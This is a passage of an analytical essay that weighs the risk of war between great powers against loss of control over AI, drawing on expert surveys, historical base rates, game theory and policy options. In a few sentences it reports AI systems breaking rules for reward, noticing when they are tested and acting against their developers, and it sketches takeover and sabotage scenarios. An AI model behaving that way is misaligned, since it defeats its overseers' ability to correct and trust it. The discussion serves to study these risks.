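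Vaynman and Volpe say that their plan can work only if a cheat's secret lead would be short and the advantage from it limited. If a government believes that AGI would let the first country to build it dominate the others, cheating is too tempting and the cartel fails. Tan argues that good monitoring carries a related danger. Early in a race, proof that a rival is years from success lets the leader take its time, but near the end, proof that the leader is about to succeed may push the rival to deploy an unsafe system at once. Both arguments are reasons to reach an agreement while success still looks distant, as some players of Intelligence Rising did when they agreed to pause.

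## Expert estimates and arguments: war between states compared with loss of control

Governments have to decide how much money and attention to give to preventing war and to preventing loss of control, even if each makes the other more likely. Knowing which is more likely and which would be worse would help them decide. Researchers have often asked experts about AI, less often about war between great powers, and rarely asked the same people about both.

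### What AI researchers expect

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The group wrote to almost 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

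The main question was how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that a year earlier the median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. Those earlier figures came from 1,321 of the 2,778 researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

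The question doesn't specify how the disaster would happen. Respondents could include a nuclear war that AI set off and that ended civilisation, so the 10 per cent is not an estimate of loss of control alone. In 2023 AI Impacts asked another group of respondents specifically about disasters caused by human inability to control AI. Their median was 10 per cent, twice the figure for the general question, although the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one.

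Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction in this way encourages people to see AI as an existential threat. AI Impacts replied in its 2025 *FAQ* that people had underestimated how robust its methods are because of misunderstandings. The low response rate matters more for the mean than either side's general claims. If the 90 per cent who didn't reply would have given an average of 5 per cent (an invented figure), the mean for everyone invited would be about 6 per cent instead of 18.

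Self-selection can have an even larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk* describes a Harvard event on AI risk where the audience's median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent. Wording also affects answers to less alarming questions. Researchers in the 2024 survey gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the same chance that every occupation could be automated only by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a gap of more than 69 years between answers to similar questions in earlier work.

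Newer estimates use other thresholds. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites more than 270 experts who gave a 10 per cent chance that, without more safeguards, AI would cause over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years. A cyberattack that killed nobody could meet that threshold. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. Most saw the main risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society, but 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

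Some specialists are more worried than these averages suggest. In September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). AI Impacts probably heard from too few people like him, because it draws its sample from venues where researchers at the leading companies publish less and less.

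### A tournament that covered both dangers

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a closer comparison. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it ran from June to October 2022 and brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Longterm Wiki lists 169 participants. They estimated the chance that a given cause would kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period, and the chance that it would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, which the organisers counted as extinction. The table gives their median answers for the period up to 2100.

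| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in that field |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10 per cent of humanity | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 per cent | 4% | 8% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The specialists' figures are less comparable because AI specialists estimated the risk from AI and nuclear specialists estimated the risk from nuclear weapons. People who choose to study a danger may already be more worried about it. About half the specialists also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

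The comparison also depends on the deadline, because the superforecasters expected the danger from AI to come later. They put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 at 0.5 per cent and the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01 per cent, a ratio of 50 to 1.

In 2022 the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about how dangerous such AI would be.

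### How often great powers fight

The tournament's nuclear figures could include a war between India and Pakistan, and they leave out a war in which engineered pathogens caused most of the deaths. Estimates of war between great powers therefore need other evidence.

On a fairly strict count there have been seven such wars since 1815: the Crimean War, the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870, both world wars, and the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other. Seven wars in 211 years is a rate of 3.3 per cent a year. If that rate still applied, the chance of another in the next thirty years would be about 64 per cent.

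However, there has been no such war since 1953. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened, adds two imaginary years to the record, one with a war and one without. After 73 years without a war, it gives a yearly chance of 1/75, or 1.3 per cent, and about 33 per cent over thirty years.

Much of the difference between 33 and 64 per cent comes from different assumptions about whether the world changed after 1945, most obviously because of nuclear weapons. The long peace is weaker evidence of such a change than it looks, because a gap of 73 years would still occur about 9 per cent of the time at the old rate. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the post-war peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before the statistics alone showed that large wars had become rarer. But people who think deterrence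 works can also explain why leaders would be afraid to attack, so their case doesn't rest only on statistics.

None of the seven wars killed hundreds of millions of people, so history gives no direct figure for how often such a war becomes a catastrophe. In Clauset's data, wars with ten times as many battle deaths are roughly a third as common. If that pattern held for wars larger than the Second World War, a much larger war would be quite possible. Nuclear arsenals might break the pattern by making large wars either rarer or far deadlier.

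Notes from Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, give a ten-year base rate of 21.5 per cent for deadly wars in general, using data for 1400 to 2000. One note suggests a chance of about 25 per cent for the coming decade if superintelligence doesn't arrive, including 20 percentage points from a war between China and Taiwan. Such a war might not draw in America, and even if it did, it might stay far below the threshold for catastrophe.

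### Ratings that look like probabilities

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, asked about rivalry and loss of control in the same survey. Respondents rated the impact and likelihood of 47 conditions that might accompany advanced AI. An arms race scored 0.86 for impact and 0.67 for likelihood, AI that seeks influence scored 0.84 and 0.65, and AI failures in general scored 0.68 and 0.74.

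Respondents were ranking conditions on a scale, so the second number doesn't mean a 67 per cent chance of an arms race. They rated four alternatives for how the race might go (cooperation, isolation, monopoly and an arms race), and the likelihood scores add up to 2.16. Probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes would add up to 1. Kilian and colleagues also received 79 sets of answers about likelihood but only 42 about impact, so multiplying the two scores would combine the views of different groups. Nor does the score for an arms race measure the likelihood of war. The survey suggests little more than that people who study AI risk worried about rivalry and misaligned systems to a similar degree in 2022.

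### Why subtraction and ranking fail

The superforecasters' estimates of 4 per cent for nuclear weapons and 2.13 per cent for AI may include some of the same futures. If an AI system gave a false warning and a president launched missiles, AI and nuclear weapons would both be causes. The difference of about two percentage points may therefore not measure how much greater the danger from war is.

A newer survey has a similar problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes asking people about a catastrophe from any source that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity, and about one on that scale "directly caused by AI". A war that grew out of an AI race would count towards the first answer but probably not the second, so subtracting the second from the first would treat the war as a danger unrelated to AI.

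The surveys also cover different periods, and their respondents differ in their knowledge and fears. A ranking of the two risks would reflect all these differences as well as any difference in the risks themselves. The estimates are more useful for ruling out extreme positions. Neither danger looks negligible, and most respondents don't consider either nearly certain this century.

### The two dangers side by side

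Probability is only one of the things that a comparison has to include.

| | War between great powers | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 33 to 64 per cent in thirty years for any such war, from base rates; much lower for a catastrophic one | A median of 10 per cent from AI researchers in 2023, with no deadline |
| Worst outcome | Billions of deaths, mostly from famine | Extinction, or a permanent end to human self-government |
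| Chance of recovery | Probably good if many people and some industry survive | Good if people contain the failure early; perhaps none afterwards |
| Warning time | Often months of tension, then minutes to judge a missile alert | Possibly years of smaller incidents; possibly none if a system hides its aims |
| Precedent | Two world wars, but no full-scale war between nuclear powers | Small incidents, but no catastrophe |
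| Dependence on future AI | None for war itself; heavy for a preventive war over AGI | Heavy |
| Quality of evidence | Good on war, poor on AI's contribution to it | Real incidents and experiments, but theory for the worst cases |

In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues used climate modelling to estimate that a full-scale nuclear war between America and Russia could kill more than five billion people through famine, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. The estimate depends on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere, and other scientists dispute that amount.

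### Is loss of control worse because it could be permanent?

Rendall and colleagues distinguish three dangers in an AI race: a country could be overtaken by its rival, the race could lead to war, or humans could lose control of AI. They argue that the first two are familiar from older arms races, but that the third could be far worse because it might end human control over the future.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave an ethical argument for this view in 1984. He compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everybody. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war also prevents all the generations that might have followed. Most people think the reverse. If Parfit was right, a small chance of extinction can outweigh a much larger chance of a terrible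 war that humanity survives.

But loss of control would not necessarily cause extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even a disaster that killed billions would leave humanity alive, unless something else killed all the survivors. After a nuclear war, hunger and cold could kill survivors, but the fighting would stop when the weapons ran out. A hostile AI system could keep pursuing survivors, though it would need working factories, power supplies and a reason to do so. It might instead leave people alive but permanently powerless.

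Even if we count only people alive today, whether the superforecasters' medians rank AI above nuclear weapons depends on how many people a catastrophe short of extinction would kill. Suppose that extinction kills 8 billion people and any lesser catastrophe kills 800 million. If we treat the medians as a single consistent forecast, expected deaths by 2100 are about 37 million from nuclear weapons and 44 million from AI. If a typical nuclear catastrophe short of extinction killed 1.6 billion people instead, the nuclear figure would rise to 69 million, above the figure for AI. Someone who gives great weight to future generations will care much more about the probability of extinction, and the median for that is much higher for AI.

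The argument from permanence is strong for people who believe that losing control of AI would probably be irreversible and that the loss of future generations matters enormously. It is weaker for people who doubt either claim. War could also have permanent effects if a rigid regime followed it.

### Is war the better-founded danger?

The case for giving priority to war is that great powers have fought repeatedly, already have the weapons to kill billions, and need no superintelligence to use them. Rendall and colleagues call it a statistical near-certainty that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run. That is true if the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level above zero. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of failure is 63 per cent over a century and keeps rising after that. If the yearly risk instead started at 1 per cent and fell steadily, halving every twenty years, the total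 chance of failure would never exceed about 25 per cent.

Precedents such as the two world wars show that great powers fight, but they don't show how much AI adds to the danger or that AGI would lead to war. The argument that AGI could provoke a preventive war assumes leaders will believe that AI will soon bring a decisive advantage, so it depends on future technology nearly as much as arguments about loss of control do. The danger from hurried decisions and faulty warnings is better founded because today's systems can already cause both.

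Loss of control has become less speculative. Rendall and colleagues note that AI systems have knowingly broken rules in pursuit of reward, and that the leading ones can often tell when they are being tested. In the incidents of 2026, agents acted against their developers' intentions on real networks. None of this shows that a future system could defeat human attempts to stop it, which remains the weakest step in the argument. The researcher Rose Hadshar, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concluded in 2023 that the evidence didn't justify great confidence either that AI systems seeking power against human wishes are a major threat to humanity's survival or that they are no threat at all. The newer evidence mainly makes it harder to defend the view that they are no threat.

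Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Such leaders are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but also less likely to prepare for a system that escapes control. If a dramatic demonstration changed their minds, they might both take safety more seriously and become more willing to attack.

### Risk factors and slow accumulation

Another position is that the two dangers can't be separated. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord introduced the idea of an existential risk factor, something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without necessarily being one. Its contribution is the difference between two probabilities:

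contribution = P(catastrophe as things stand) − P(catastrophe if the factor were at its lowest)

Ord put the total existential risk over the next century at one in six, including one in ten from AI that doesn't share human aims and one in a thousand directly from nuclear war. He guessed that about a tenth of the total, or 1.7 percentage points, would disappear if everyone knew that the great powers would not fight each other. That is about 17 times his estimate of the direct risk from nuclear war, because fear of great-power war leads states to build dangerous technology and makes them less able to cooperate.

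These estimates are Ord's own judgements, and he did not claim precision, but his method avoids counting the same risk twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of losing control of AI is 5 per cent and would be 3 per cent if the great powers trusted each other. Two percentage points then depend on both rivalry and misalignment, so either better diplomacy or better engineering could remove them. Listing 5 per cent under "AI" and another 2 per cent under "rivalry" would count those two points twice.

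The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative AI risk. A decisive catastrophe comes from an overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative one, many smaller disruptions weaken societies until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. A society might survive cyberattacks, job losses, false information or a regional war, but each could leave its government less able to handle the next crisis.

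A small example shows why speed matters here. Suppose a society's ability to cope starts at 100, each shock removes 15 points, and 3 points return each year until the society has fully recovered. If shocks come every five years, it recovers completely each time. If the same shocks come every three years, it has time to regain only 9 points between them, so it loses 6 points per cycle and the seventh shock takes it below 50.

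Accumulative risk is difficult to test because almost any bad event can count as another step towards collapse. Societies also learn from shocks, and may recover faster from later ones. Researchers could make the idea more precise by measuring how quickly institutions recover, for example whether hospitals and power companies restore services faster or slower after successive cyberattacks.

Although the two dangers are connected, we can still say some things about each separately. For example, an emergency telephone line between armies mostly affects war, and research on detecting deceptive models mostly affects loss of control. The connection matters most for policies that reduce one danger by increasing the other.

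### Racing to keep a lead

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for an American lead in AI. Rendall and colleagues quote his argument that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could use part of it to work on safety while AI is rapidly improving itself. America could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. He also feared that if an authoritarian government won the race, it could use superintelligence to make its rule permanent.

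Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had likewise argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies building powerful AI first. In September 2026 he called for slower development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate models, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. These positions are compatible if the leading countries can slow down without being overtaken. A one-year lead helps safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it.

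*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is in no one's interest, not even the likely winner's. It lists four assumptions behind racing: AGI is feasible soon, it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a country's safety depends on who gets that advantage, and rivals are racing or likely to. The paper also acknowledges arguments for speed. AGI could bring large benefits sooner, and safety researchers may need advanced systems both to study and to help with their work.

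Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the racers' view with payoffs. If neither of two countries races, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. But if any race lowers both countries' payoffs by 2, because it makes war and accidents more likely, racing alone gives 2, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. If the rival races, racing gives 0 and holding back gives −2. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival racing is below one in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified if the rival is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and think a country's own behaviour influences its rival's.

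Their "many risks" argument lists five ways AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- a takeover by misaligned AGI
- misuse by whoever controls obedient AGI
- preventive war
- accumulative collapse
- a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do as they are told

If each of the five had an independent 2 per cent chance (an invented figure), the chance of at least one would be nearly 10 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the five rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest. This is only partly right, because misuse and preventive war both depend on AGI giving a decisive advantage, or on leaders believing that it would. Someone convinced by Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons should lower the probability of misuse a lot and of preventive war somewhat.

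Rendall and colleagues raise further objections to Aschenbrenner's plan. China might attack before America reached superintelligence. An American monopoly could also give power to a dictator within America. The plan needs a government that would use its lead to work on safety, but they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned. They also doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and warn that talk of a race may lead it to try.

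The argument for having a lead in AI is most convincing when the alternative is falling behind a careless rival. It is much less convincing as a reason to widen an existing lead, because a wider lead frightens the rival and no one has shown that the leader would use it for safety. No team in Intelligence Rising delayed its most powerful system for the sake of safety.

### Slowing down alone

A country that slows down alone lowers the chance of an accident in its own laboratories but makes its rival more likely to finish first. Suppose the leader's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if built at full speed and a 4 per cent chance if built with more care, while the rival's has a 20 per cent chance. If the rival has a 10 per cent chance of finishing first when the leader goes at full speed, the total risk from whichever system is finished first is 11 per cent. Slowing down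 lowers that risk as long as the rival's chance of finishing first stays below about 44 per cent.

A leader can therefore gain a lot from caution if it is far ahead, but may gain little if it is barely ahead. The calculation assumes that nobody else becomes more careful or more reckless in response. A leader that slowed down might also reassure a rival that was considering preventive war. But if the rival then took the lead, the former leader would have the same motive to attack that the rival had before.

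### Threatening sabotage

A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project accepts a higher risk of war in return for a lower risk of a monopoly or a runaway system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that carefully designed deterrence could be an alternative to racing, so not all opponents of a race reject such threats.

Threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects could increase the risk of losing control of AI as well as the risk of war. A government that fears sabotage has reason to hide its data centres and restrict who knows about its work, which would give outside experts fewer chances to find faults in its systems. A saboteur who corrupted training data or monitoring software might also make an AI system harder to control. Threats are more defensible if they are limited to cutting the power to an identified project, but the threatened government would have to trust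 its rival to stop there.

### A single international project

Merging the leading efforts would remove the race between them and, in principle, reduce all three dangers that Rendall and colleagues describe. If three separate projects each had a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 14 per cent. One joint project would be safer unless its own chance of causing one was higher than that. It would also have more time, because no rival would be about to overtake it.

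Governments would first have to join the project and stop their secret work, the step at which the Baruch Plan failed. The project would then give great power to whoever ran it, and if its only design contained a mistake, there might be no independent rival system to reveal it. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so a monopoly might only delay others from building it. The value of that delay would depend on whether the project had learned to control such systems and shared what it knew.

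They are more hopeful about joint research on safety, which could succeed even if broader agreements fail. No government benefits if its rival loses control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share a solution. During the Cold War, America gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. AI safety methods are harder to share because they can also make a rival's military systems more reliable. Methods for detecting deception or shutting a system down are probably a better place to start than methods for making it follow orders.
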